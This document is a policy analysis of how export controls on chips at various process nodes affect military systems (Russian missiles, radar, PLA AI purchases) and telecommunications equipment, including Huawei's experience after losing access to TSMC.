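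The Pentagon also expects hardening to work at FinFET nodes. In 2022 its strategic chips came from lines at 150 and 45 nm, and it was paying for a new silicon-on-insulator line at 90 nm. Shenoy's roadmap lists two to three times the existing capability for the 90 nm line, a hundredfold improvement for designs at GlobalFoundries' 12 nm and Intel's 16 nm nodes, and a demonstration at 5 or 7 nm. These were targets, not test results, but they include chips for the most demanding radiation conditions. Small transistors can be hardened, though they need different protection. Hardened chips are usually a decade or more behind commercial ones because the market is small and qualification is slow.

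### What investigators found in Russian weapons

The war in Ukraine has provided the largest public collection of chips from weapons used in combat. Investigators take apart missiles and drones that crashed or failed to explode, and read the markings on their components. They usually record the maker, model and function of each part but not its node, which has to be inferred from the kind of chip.

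| Investigator | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI (2022) | 27 types of weapon and equipment | At least 450 types of foreign component |
| CAR | Russian equipment used in Ukraine | More than 650 component models from 144 foreign makers |
| NAKO (2026) | Remnants of two Oreshnik missiles | Mostly Russian and Belarusian chips of low and medium complexity |
| NAKO (2026) | One Iskander-M navigation system | 78 per cent of identified components from the United States |
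| Ukrainian military intelligence (2026) | 202 weapon systems | 5,816 foreign components |

*Silicon Lifeline*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, examines cruise missiles, communications equipment and jammers. RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022) includes a count of the components. Many of the parts are also common in household goods such as microwave ovens and were not subject to export controls, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

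Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, found that Russia uses the same electronics in different weapons. Parts of the onboard computer in the Kh-101 cruise missile are identical to those in the Ka-52 attack helicopter. The satellite navigation units in the cruise missiles the group examined use the same foreign components. Standard parts simplify production, but they make several weapons depend on the same few suppliers.

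NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, attributes 78 per cent of the parts identified in the Iskander-M to the United States, 9.4 per cent to Japan, and 6.3 per cent each to Taiwan and Switzerland. The sample may be small, since these shares fit 25, 3, 2 and 2 parts out of 32. Analog Devices made almost 40 per cent of the American parts and Texas Instruments about 12 per cent. Both companies specialise in analogue chips, most of which are made on mature processes.

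Oreshnik, a newer and larger ballistic missile, relies much less on imports, according to NAKO's *What is Oreshnik made of* (2026), which covers remnants from strikes in November 2024 and January 2026. Russia's leading chipmaker, Mikron, manufactures at 90 nm and older. Miller, in *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, calls the country's chip industry small and technologically backward, but says it largely supplies the defence industry. One of Russia's most threatening missiles can thus run mainly on chips from factories about twenty years behind the leading edge.

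Drones use similar parts. According to the President of Ukraine, they contain American converters and sensors, Swiss-made microcontrollers, and British microcomputers for flight control. DW adds that German media reported Infineon transistors in a Geran-5.

Some of the larger totals may be unreliable. After one attack with 496 drones and 53 missiles, Ukraine's president announced that the weapons had contained 102,785 foreign components, including 100,688 in the drones. The drone figure is exactly 203 × 496, so officials evidently assumed 203 parts per drone. Only about 250 of the drones were Shaheds, the Iranian-designed model that Russia builds as the Geran, and the others may have contained fewer parts.

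One chip recently found in a weapon does come from below the 16/14 nm line. TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, from an S-71M cruise missile. Samsung makes the computer's processor at 8 nm. The Jetson Orin is a mass-market product and a missile needs only one, so a smuggler can carry enough for many missiles in a suitcase.

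### Would a line at 16/14 nm deny these weapons?

Most of the recovered electronics are converters, microcontrollers, power chips and motion sensors, which come mainly from nodes above the line. Russia has used them to build effective weapons in large numbers. B4Ukraine counts more than 500 ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine between the start of 2026 and September. Ukrainian officials told reporters in August that Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones that month.

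Sanctions can't be the main reason Russian weapons use older chips, because the United States also keeps decades-old chips in its best weapons even though it has far better access to new ones. Still, the teardowns don't show which chips Russia would use if it could buy any. Its engineers may have used older ones because they had no choice, and better processors might make the weapons harder to jam or able to find moving targets.

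Restrictions on older chips can still degrade weapons somewhat. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* quotes Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who says cautiously that the Iskander's accuracy has fallen significantly. He cites complaints on Russian military channels about the quality of components, particularly foreign ones. The evidence is thin and comes from one side in the war, but it fits the calculation for inertial navigation, in which a small measurement error causes a large miss.

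If that explanation is right, Russia has more difficulty replacing precise sensors and converters than ordinary logic chips. B4Ukraine reaches a similar conclusion and wants governments to focus on the parts most important to particular weapons, rather than on every shipment of electronics. Such controls would have to name individual products and stop intermediaries from reselling them. The controls may still achieve little for simpler parts, because Russia has already found Chinese and Taiwanese replacements for the Dutch components in its Shaheds, and China has about 30 per cent of the world's foundry capacity at mature nodes.

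## What do armed forces gain from leading-edge chips?

Old chips are good enough to steer a missile, but armed forces have two uses for new ones. The first is processing sensor data on board aircraft, satellites and drones, where sensors can produce more data than an older processor can handle on the power available. Defence companies have tested prototype chips for this made on Intel's 18A process, but nobody has publicly named a weapon that carries one. The second is training and running, in data centres, the AI models that armed forces want for planning, intelligence, cyber operations and weapons design. Purchase records show that the Chinese military wants American accelerators for this work, but not how many it has or how much they help.

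### Digital radar and the power budget

A phased-array radar has hundreds or thousands of small antenna elements instead of a dish. To listen in one direction, it shifts the signal from each element so that echoes from that direction line up, then adds the signals. Older arrays do this with analogue circuits and digitise only the sum, so they have to choose a direction before recording anything. A digital array records each element's signal separately, so its processor can use the same echoes to listen in many directions at once and can adjust the sums to cancel out a jammer.

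Suppose each element delivers 250 million samples per second, and each sample consists of two 12-bit numbers:

data rate per element = 250 million × 24 bits = 6 gigabits per second

An array of 1,000 elements produces 6 terabits per second, a thousand times as much as an analogue array that digitises a single sum. To form one beam, which means listening in one direction, the processor multiplies each sample by a weight and adds the result to a total. That takes about eight arithmetic operations per sample:

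operations per beam = 1,000 × 250 million × 8 = 2 trillion per second

The table assumes that a 16 nm-class chip uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and that an 18A chip uses a fifth of that. The factor of five comes from *Intel Secure Enclave*, in which Gleason, who runs Intel's government technology business, compares 18A with the older Intel 16 process. Gleason has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because TSMC's advertised savings from 16 nm to 2 nm multiply to about a sevenfold reduction.

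| Array | Operations per second | Power at 16 nm class | Power at 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 elements, 1 beam | 2 trillion | 4 W | 0.8 W |
| 1,000 elements, 100 beams | 200 trillion | 400 W | 80 W |
| 4,000 elements, 400 beams | 3,200 trillion | 6,400 W | 1,280 W |

The array in the last row is twice as wide and twice as tall. Its beams are narrower, so it needs four times as many to cover the same area of sky, and the processing rises 16-fold. Mathematical shortcuts can reduce the processing if the elements form a regular grid, but it still grows much faster than the size of the antenna.

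The value of the saving depends on the platform. If each of the 1,000 elements transmits 10 watts for a tenth of the time at 40 per cent efficiency, the transmitter draws 2,500 watts on average, so cutting the processor's power from 400 to 80 watts is useful for a fighter aircraft but not transformative. A small drone may not have 400 watts to spare. A satellite also has to radiate its heat into space, and a radiator near room temperature gives off only about 400 watts per square metre. The older processor would therefore need about a square metre of radiator, and the newer one a fifth of that. Sending the raw data to the ground for processing is impractical because 6 terabits per second is far more than a satellite's radio link can carry.

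In an all-digital infrared sensor, the constraint is space, because every pixel needs its own converter and counter underneath it. The data rate is more modest. A sensor with 4 million pixels, taking 100 pictures a second at 14 bits per pixel, produces 5.6 gigabits per second, less than one element of the radar. A pixel 10 micrometres across covers 100 square micrometres, which has room for about 3,750 transistors at the density of Intel's 14 nm process and 23,800 at that of 18A. The designer can use the extra transistors to filter the image or detect movement inside the pixel, so that the sensor sends an alert instead of every picture. Making the pixels much smaller helps less, because lenses cannot focus infrared light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength, which is about 10 micrometres for many heat-sensing cameras.

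Gleason concedes that a custom chip can take years to develop and that cost and schedule often matter more to defence programmes than performance. A small order spreads the cost of the masks over few chips, which makes each chip expensive. An aircraft radar costing millions can absorb that expense, but a cheap drone cannot.

### From Trusted Foundry to Secure Enclave

The Pentagon once had a secure supplier close to the leading edge. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry programme with IBM, which made sensitive military chips at its commercial plants in New York and Vermont. GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, took over the plants in 2015. It kept making trusted chips, but when it gave up on 7 nm in 2018, the Pentagon had no trusted supplier for any newer node.

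The National Academies concluded in 2024 that the US military could not maintain a dedicated leading-edge plant for its small and varied orders, and that leading chip companies sometimes avoid its business. They advised the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", letting commercial customers use each new node first but fielding systems that use it before any other armed force. The Pentagon would have to accept more security risk than it has in the past to do this.

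The Pentagon's main attempt to follow this approach began in 2021 with the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C) programme, which paid for outside companies to try Intel's 18A process while Intel was still developing it. Intel describes three phases. It first developed the process and the design tools, then brought in early commercial and defence customers. Finally, defence companies sent prototype designs to the factory and tested the resulting chips.

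RAMP-C's participants included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. The subsidy covered the cost of working with an unfinished design kit, which these companies would normally refuse to do. In return, Intel learned how potential customers rated 18A for power, speed, area and cost. Intel announced the programme's end in summer 2026 without naming any customer that had placed a production order because of it.

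Secure Enclave, the follow-on programme, is meant to supply chips in quantity. The government finalised Intel's award of up to $3 billion in November 2024. That is about a tenth of the cost of a new leading-edge factory, so Intel adds security measures to its commercial plants instead of building a separate one. The money came from the same fund as Intel's commercial subsidy, so the government cut that subsidy from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion.

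RAMP-C showed that defence companies can design chips for 18A and get working silicon back. But a test chip may contain only a few circuits for measuring the process, and even a product prototype has not been through the tests that a weapon needs, which often take years. Some contracts may be secret, but according to public information the American military can now use 18A, and there is no evidence yet that this has given it an advantage in the field.

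### The case for data-centre AI

The US government justifies its controls on accelerators by pointing to the military uses of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and advanced conventional weapons. It says they can also make military decisions faster and more accurate, and improve planning and logistics. It concludes that these capabilities require advanced chips because the models need great processing power, and that China wants the capabilities in order to overtake the American military.

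The rule asserts most of these links but does not show how much a better model improves any military task. The argument is also stronger for some tasks than others. Designing a nuclear weapon relies on physical simulation, and the United States completed the basic designs in its present arsenal before it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In June 1993, the world's fastest supercomputer performed about 60 billion high-precision operations per second, and a single A100 can perform more than 100 times as many. A country does not need the newest node to design a nuclear weapon, although more computing helps designers study ageing warheads or test more variants.

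The argument that armed forces gain from leading-edge chips is stronger for decision support. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites systems that armed forces outside China already have, including the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta. It examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, choose targets, interfere with satellite signals and predict political unrest. The PLA also hopes such tools will compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

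Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They look like experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the resulting products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, provided the first detailed evidence about chips. It searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, counting FPGAs as well as GPUs. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the paper found no orders for high-end Chinese equivalents.

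Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence. The sellers were Chinese intermediaries, and none of the seven CSET identified was on an American restriction list. CSET concluded that rules aimed at military buyers were unlikely to work and recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, though it opposed a complete embargo. Four months later, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all buyers in China.

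Intermediaries are hard to police because there are so many. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024.

The largest study of chip purchases so far is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 named particular accelerators. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the H100 in 58, the A800 in 70 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made the last two for the Chinese market. Orders for each model continued after the United States banned it. Some buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic.

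WireScreen's records do not fully support its title. They show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that the deliveries took place, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. They also leave out secret purchases, which the PLA does not publish.

A few records show what the buyers wanted the chips for. In January 2024, a military cyber unit sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. Hashcat needs no AI model, and each additional chip lets it test more guesses. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI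 hardware between 2023 and 2026. However, many documents in their collection required domestic technology, and they could not estimate how much the PLA relies on American chips.

Purchases by military-linked institutions have continued. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for $123,000. The university has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. Its management school bought the chips, so they may have no military purpose. But another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is standard work in aircraft and missile design.

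Renting chips is cheap. In January 2026 the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the price was about $1.50 per chip-hour, well below the open-market price of $2.65 for an H100 in November 2026. At $1.50, a 20-million-yuan contract that WireScreen found between the PLA's logistics force and a commercial computing provider would rent about 210 chips for a year. When the PLA rents chips already in China, customs officers have no shipment to intercept. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. The rule will be hard to enforce inside Chinese data centres.

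### Does a military need enough chips for controls to matter?

Nvidia argues that these orders are too small to matter. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-server cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if every server held eight A100s, the cluster would take about 33 years to complete the earlier example training run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

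But a military can use a large model without training one. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on two H100s, and the laboratory that asked for 16 could run eight copies. Heavier use is also affordable. An intelligence agency that wanted to process a trillion tokens of intercepted text every day would need roughly 1,800 H100s, at the speed of about 6,300 tokens per second that Huawei's engineers cite for one running DeepSeek-R1. The chips would cost about $48 million, less than the university's cluster.

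Small orders can therefore be militarily useful, which weakens Nvidia's argument but also makes export controls harder to enforce. A government that can stop shipments of 100,000 accelerators may be unable to stop 16, or even 2,000. The PLA can buy small numbers of chips through a shell company, rent them, or use a civilian university's machines. The research group C4ADS (2026) lists university purchases among the main ways restricted Nvidia chips still reach China.

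Supporters of the controls reply that the aim is to limit the computing capacity of the whole country. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's best models, and that the PLA then adopts them. In one request from August 2025, the PLA sought a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. In another, it sought to use DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. If a chip shortage delays or weakens the next Chinese model, the PLA is affected too, even if it can easily obtain the few chips needed to run that model.

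The figures support this reply where training is concerned. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) mentions more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips, over 50 times the value of WireScreen's largest military contract. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's AI ambitions. Rizzo's "millions to spare" is hard to reconcile with Huawei's admission that it cannot meet demand, although the government could put military orders first.

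However, controls on national capacity hurt the PLA only if it benefits from having the newest models. An older model may translate documents or compare images almost as well. The PLA can also download models that foreign companies have published, even if the controls hold back Chinese laboratories.

Testing older and newer models on the same military tasks would help show how much a year's delay in China's civilian AI matters to the PLA. The delay would matter little if a year-old model found nearly as many ships in satellite images or weaknesses in a network as the newest one, but a great deal if the newest model could carry out cyber operations that its predecessor could not. Armed forces can run such tests on their own systems, but they rarely publish the results.

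It would also help to know how much computing the PLA uses and whether it has to wait for it. Delivery records, data-centre logs or captured equipment would be better evidence of this than requests to suppliers. If military projects always get the chips they ask for while civilian companies queue, the controls mainly slow civilian work. There are some signs of military shortages. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds supercomputers for the PLA, had to reissue some tenders because nobody had fulfilled them. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that military buyers lowered some of their technical requirements and took about a year to adapt. That suggests the controls temporarily disrupted direct purchases. Their effect on the models available to the PLA could be larger, but nobody has measured it publicly.

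## Which parts of a telecommunications network need advanced nodes?

A 5G base station does much the same arithmetic as a digital radar, so mobile networks also benefit from newer nodes, though they depend on them less than AI developers do. Premium phones, fast optical links and the largest switches need advanced chips to be competitive. A base station can run on 14 nm chips if the operator accepts bulkier equipment and a higher electricity bill. Huawei has had to test this trade-off since 2020, when US rules cut it off from TSMC.

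### From the handset to the core network

When someone sends a photo from a phone, the phone's modem turns the data into a radio signal. A radio unit on a mast receives the signal and converts it back into digital form. A baseband unit, often at the foot of the mast, corrects errors and schedules which phone transmits when. Optical fibre then carries the data to routers and switches, which direct it to its destination.

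Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei design many of their own network chips. Qualcomm, Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia and Intel compete for much of the remaining business, according to *Telecom Semiconductor Market 2026* (Shabeer, 2026). The table lists the main digital chip at each stage in products on sale in 2025 and 2026.

| Stage | Chip | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | 3 nm |
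| Phone | Huawei Kirin 9030 | Improved SMIC 7 nm |
| Baseband | Ericsson RAN Processor 6672 | Intel 4 |
| Radio and baseband | Nokia ReefShark | 5 nm |
| Radio | Huawei Tiangang | 7 nm |
| Optical link, short | Marvell Ara, 1.6 terabits per second | 3 nm |
| Optical link, long | Nokia PSE-6s, 1.2 terabits per second | 5 nm |
| Router | Nokia FP5 | 7 nm |
| Switch | Broadcom Tomahawk 6, 102.4 terabits per second | 3 nm |

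Phone chips are among the first to move to each new node. A phone runs on a battery and can shed only a few watts of heat, and makers sell enough phones to keep the cost of chip design and masks low per unit.

Base-station chips have usually been a generation or two behind the most advanced node because the equipment is larger and sells in much smaller numbers, according to Light Reading's *Huawei has a chip problem, but it's far from being a write-off*. Heat and weight still matter, since a radio unit hangs on a mast and usually has no fan. Ericsson's Intel 4 chips have four times the capacity and twice the energy efficiency of its previous generation, according to Wccftech's *Intel 4 Process Node Powers Ericsson*, though some of that gain must come from redesign. In July 2023 Ericsson confirmed that it would use Intel's 18A for a later generation, Converge Digest reports.

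Pulses of light blur together as they travel along an optical link. A digital signal processor (DSP) at each end reverses the blurring, which at 400 gigabits per second means processing tens of billions of samples per second. In many products, the DSP sits inside a finger-sized plug-in module that can shed only 15 to 30 watts of heat. Based on the power savings TSMC claims for its newer nodes, a DSP that uses 10 watts at 5 nm would use about 32 watts at 16 nm, more than the whole module can shed. According to Strand Consult's *Are Huawei´s customers facing supply chain challenges?*, written around the end of 2023, 400-gigabit long-distance equipment requires 7 nm chips.

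Large switches need new nodes for a different reason. A switch must pass data from any port to any other, so if one chip cannot handle all the ports, some of the chips' capacity goes to links between them. Broadcom's 7 nm switch chip, Tomahawk 4, handles 25.6 terabits per second. It takes twelve Tomahawk 4 chips to match one 3 nm Tomahawk 6. Eight use half their capacity for outside ports, and the other four connect those eight.

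Most telecommunications equipment has much less capacity than that. Ericsson's Router 6678, which gathers traffic from many cell sites, handles 4.8 terabits per second. Broadcom was already selling a 16 nm switch chip with 12.8 terabits per second of capacity before 2020. A router does more work on each packet than a switch does, but 16 nm is probably good enough for this part of the network.

### The parts that stay on other processes

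The analogue parts of the network do not follow the node scale used for logic chips. Phones use gallium arsenide for their main transmitting amplifiers, while base stations increasingly use gallium nitride, for the same reasons that military radars do. The switches that connect a phone's antenna to different circuits are usually silicon-on-insulator chips made at mature nodes.

Filters, which keep neighbouring radio bands apart, often contain no transistors. In a phone they are slivers of crystal that vibrate at the wanted frequency, and in a base station they are often metal or ceramic cavities. Power chips are still made on mature nodes. Optical links need lasers, which manufacturers make from materials such as indium phosphide because silicon emits light very poorly.

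These parts have their own suppliers and shortages. In 2020, Huawei was still buying large quantities of radio components from Japan, South Korea and Europe, according to McNamara, an analyst at Mobile Experts.

### How antenna arrays increase computing

Many 5G base stations have 32 or 64 antennas in one panel, an arrangement called massive MIMO (multiple input, multiple output). The panel sends each phone's signal from every antenna, with small differences in timing and strength, so that the waves add up at that phone and largely cancel at the others. This technique, called beamforming, lets the station send different data to several phones at once on the same frequency.

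As in a digital radar, weighting one sample takes about eight operations, and the processor does this for every antenna and every signal. A radio channel needs roughly as many samples per second as its bandwidth in hertz, so

operations per second = antennas × bandwidth × simultaneous signals × 8

| Radio unit | Antennas | Bandwidth | Signals | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | 4 | 20 MHz | 4 | 2.6 billion |
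| 5G, small array | 8 | 200 MHz | 4 | 51 billion |
| 5G, medium array | 32 | 200 MHz | 8 | 410 billion |
| 5G, large array | 64 | 200 MHz | 16 | 1,640 billion |

The large array does 640 times as much of this arithmetic as the 4G unit. Doubling the antennas from 32 to 64 quadruples the work if the station also serves twice as many phones.

A site usually has three such panels facing different directions, so weighting the samples for three large arrays takes 4.9 trillion operations per second. The station also has to filter the signals, correct errors and calculate the weights, which takes work that grows with the square of the number of signals. If all the digital processing takes 50 times as many operations as the weighting, the site's digital chips would draw about 490 watts at 2 picojoules per operation, the figure used earlier for a 16 nm-class radar processor. With the savings TSMC claims,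 they would draw 220 watts at 7 nm, 155 watts at 5 nm and 100 watts at 3 nm.

Strand Consult, which had access to a teardown of Huawei equipment, counts two 7 nm Tiangang chips in each 64-antenna panel and at least two 7 nm Balong chips in the baseband unit, or at least eight for the site. The 220 watts, if divided among eight chips, would come to about 28 watts each, which is plausible for equipment of this kind.

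An operator using 16 nm chips instead of 5 nm ones would therefore pay for about 335 extra watts at each site. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $440 a year per site, or $44 million a year for a network of 100,000 sites. The added expense would matter to an operator but would not justify going without a network.

The amplifiers use more power than the logic. Each panel in the teardown can transmit 200 watts, so at 40 per cent efficiency the amplifiers in three panels draw 1,500 watts at full power. Raising their efficiency to 50 per cent would save 300 watts, almost as much as moving the logic from 16 nm to 5 nm would.

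Size and weight may matter more to operators than electricity. Paul Scanlan, the technology chief of Huawei's carrier business, told the trade publication SDxCentral that Huawei had to replace a 7 nm chip with two or three 14 or 22 nm chips. That fits the 2.9-fold difference in density between 16 and 7 nm. "You don't need a 7-nanometer chip to make a good radio base station," he said, but added that a heavier unit costs more to install and raises the site's rent.

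### AI in the radio network

Equipment makers now want to use AI to estimate how signals travel and to aim beams better, but they disagree about whether this needs a GPU. Nokia plans to rewrite its radio software to run on Nvidia's GPUs, according to 5Gstore's *Ericsson Charts Its Own Path to AI-RAN With Custom Silicon*, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia.

Ericsson is adding small AI circuits to its own radio chips to stay within each site's power limits. In field tests, one of its AI models increased the data carried in the same radio spectrum by 10 per cent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson goes with custom silicon (rather than Nvidia GPUs) for AI RAN*. In trials with the American operator T-Mobile, AI software on Ericsson's existing radios and baseband units raised data rates by up to 15 per cent, according to *Ericsson AI in RAN* (de Looper, 2026). Ericsson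 has an interest in defending its own chips, but these results show that a network can get useful gains from AI without new hardware. Per Narvinger, who runs Ericsson's networks business, has not ruled out using GPUs later (Blackman, 2026, *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson*).

A 700-watt accelerator like the H100 would use more power than all the digital chips in the worked example, even if those chips were made at 16 nm. Nvidia also sells smaller GPUs that use less than 100 watts, and one GPU in a central building can serve several sites. The commercial case for using GPUs is stronger if the operator can rent out spare computing time. But networks built this way would compete with AI data centres for scarce wafers.

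### Cutting Huawei off from TSMC

In May 2019, the United States barred American companies from selling to Huawei without a licence. Huawei responded by replacing American chips with its own designs, and in the last quarter of that year it sold more than 50,000 5G base stations built this way, according to TechCentral's *Huawei is ditching US chips for its own silicon* (2020).

Those designs still depended on TSMC. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC made Huawei's Kirin phone processors at 7 and 5 nm and its Tiangang base-station chip at 7 nm. In May 2020 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs with American equipment, which covered nearly everything TSMC made for the company. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers (Caixin Global, 2020) until a second order in August extended the licence requirement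 to any chip made with American technology (Fortune, 2020). TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

Huawei had stockpiled Tiangang chips in the intervening months. TSMC shipped more than two million of them before the deadline, according to people familiar with the orders cited in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. At three to six chips per site, that would equip between 330,000 and 670,000 sites. China's operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of their orders. If both rates held, the stock would last one to two years, which is consistent with Huawei's assurance to operators that it could supply them through 2021 and beyond.

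McNamara's estimate was higher. He thought TSMC might deliver as many as 40 million parts of all kinds in the last two months, enough to supply Huawei's base stations for about three years if none went into phones. That was a best case, and Huawei kept selling phones.

### Phones and networks after the cut-off

The two businesses fared differently, according to Huawei's annual reports. From 2023 the company combined its sales to network operators with its sales of other business equipment, so those figures are not comparable with earlier years.

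| Revenue (billion yuan) | Phones and other consumer devices | Network operators | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467 | 297 | 859 |
| 2020 | 483 | 303 | 891 |
| 2021 | 243 | 281 | 637 |
| 2022 | 214 | 284 | 642 |
| 2023 | 251 | – | 704 |
| 2024 | 339 | – | 862 |

Huawei's revenue still rose by 3.8 per cent in 2020, to $136.7 billion, because the restrictions took full effect only late that year (Barrett (2021), in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*). In 2021 consumer revenue halved, while revenue from network operators fell by 7 per cent. According to Counterpoint Research, Huawei's share of the world smartphone market fell from 16.6 per cent in early 2020 to roughly 4 per cent a year later. Its share of the world telecommunications equipment market stayed near 30 per cent.

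Base stations need far fewer chips than phones and bring in more revenue per chip, which explains much of the difference. McNamara expected Huawei to need modem chips for about 180 million phones in 2020 but only 8.5 million base-station processors. The network business had brought in $42 billion in 2019, or nearly $5,000 for each processor it would need in 2020, compared with about $280 for each phone. A company with a limited stock of 7 nm chips would therefore put base stations first.

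Phones also have no room for two or three older chips in place of one, and customers who want longer battery life can easily switch brands. Even after American suppliers obtained licences, Qualcomm could sell Huawei only 4G versions of its phone processors, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei escapes U.S. chip ban by buying 4G Snapdragon chips*.

The comparison between Huawei's phone and network businesses is imperfect because other factors affected both. Huawei had already lost Google's apps, which hurt its phone sales outside China. It also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in late 2020, which explains part of the drop in 2021, although the chip shortage was a main reason for the sale. Meanwhile, China's state-owned operators were building the world's largest 5G network and kept buying from Huawei. A supplier without such a home market might have lost far more.

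The rules hurt Huawei's network business abroad, partly by weakening governments' confidence in its equipment. The British government had been willing to allow Huawei in the radio network. Light Reading writes that Huawei's loss of TSMC as a supplier ultimately persuaded the government to ban the company's 5G products.

Customers who stayed with Huawei got less for their money, at least for a time. According to TechCentral, substitutes for other scarce components risked raising power consumption, and Huawei promised to compensate Chinese operators for part of the extra electricity. Strand Consult reports that by late 2023 Huawei had not introduced a new baseband card since 2020, had raised some prices, and was telling certain customers that eight antennas were enough. Eight-antenna radios can use chips made at 14 nm or older nodes. The consultancy is a longstanding critic of Huawei, but its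 claims fit Scanlan's account. They also fit the difference in processing load, since an eight-antenna unit does about a thirtieth of the weighting work of a 64-antenna one.

### Huawei's partial recovery

Huawei returned to premium 5G phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, which used a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SemiAnalysis judged the chip comparable to one- to two-year-old Qualcomm processors and its modem as good as Qualcomm's best. TechCentral reported that the phone's radio switches and amplifier modules came from the Chinese companies Maxscend and OnMicro, although American suppliers usually provide such parts.

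Huawei's consumer revenue rose by 17 per cent in 2023 and by another third in 2024, but it was still 30 per cent below its 2020 level. Its chips were improving slowly. The Mate 70 Pro+ of late 2024 still used a 7 nm processor, which Fortune (2024) put about five years behind TSMC. Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights as saying that the Kirin 9030 of late 2025 brought "incremental but meaningful scaling". Many buyers evidently accepted an older node, but most of them were in China, where patriotism and government support also helped. China provided more than two-thirds of Huawei's total sales in 2023, up from 52 per cent in 2018.

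Huawei never lost its lead in networks. It was the largest supplier of radio network equipment in 2025 and gained share that year, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson unveils AI-first RAN portfolio as rivals Huawei and Nokia gain share*. The restrictions also did not stop China from building a good network. By mid-2024 the faster mid-band form of 5G covered about 95 per cent of China and 30 per cent of Europe, according to Ericsson figures cited by Light Reading. That gap mostly reflects how much each side invested, but China's coverage shows that a country does not need the newest chips for nationwide 5G.

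### How the November 2026 rule reaches phone and optical chips

The United States tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026, this time for all chip designers with headquarters or a parent company in China. The new rule makes it harder for foundries to show that a Chinese company's chip at 16 nm or below is not a restricted AI chip, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The official announcement, BIS (2026), mentions only the rule's other subject, remote access to AI chips.

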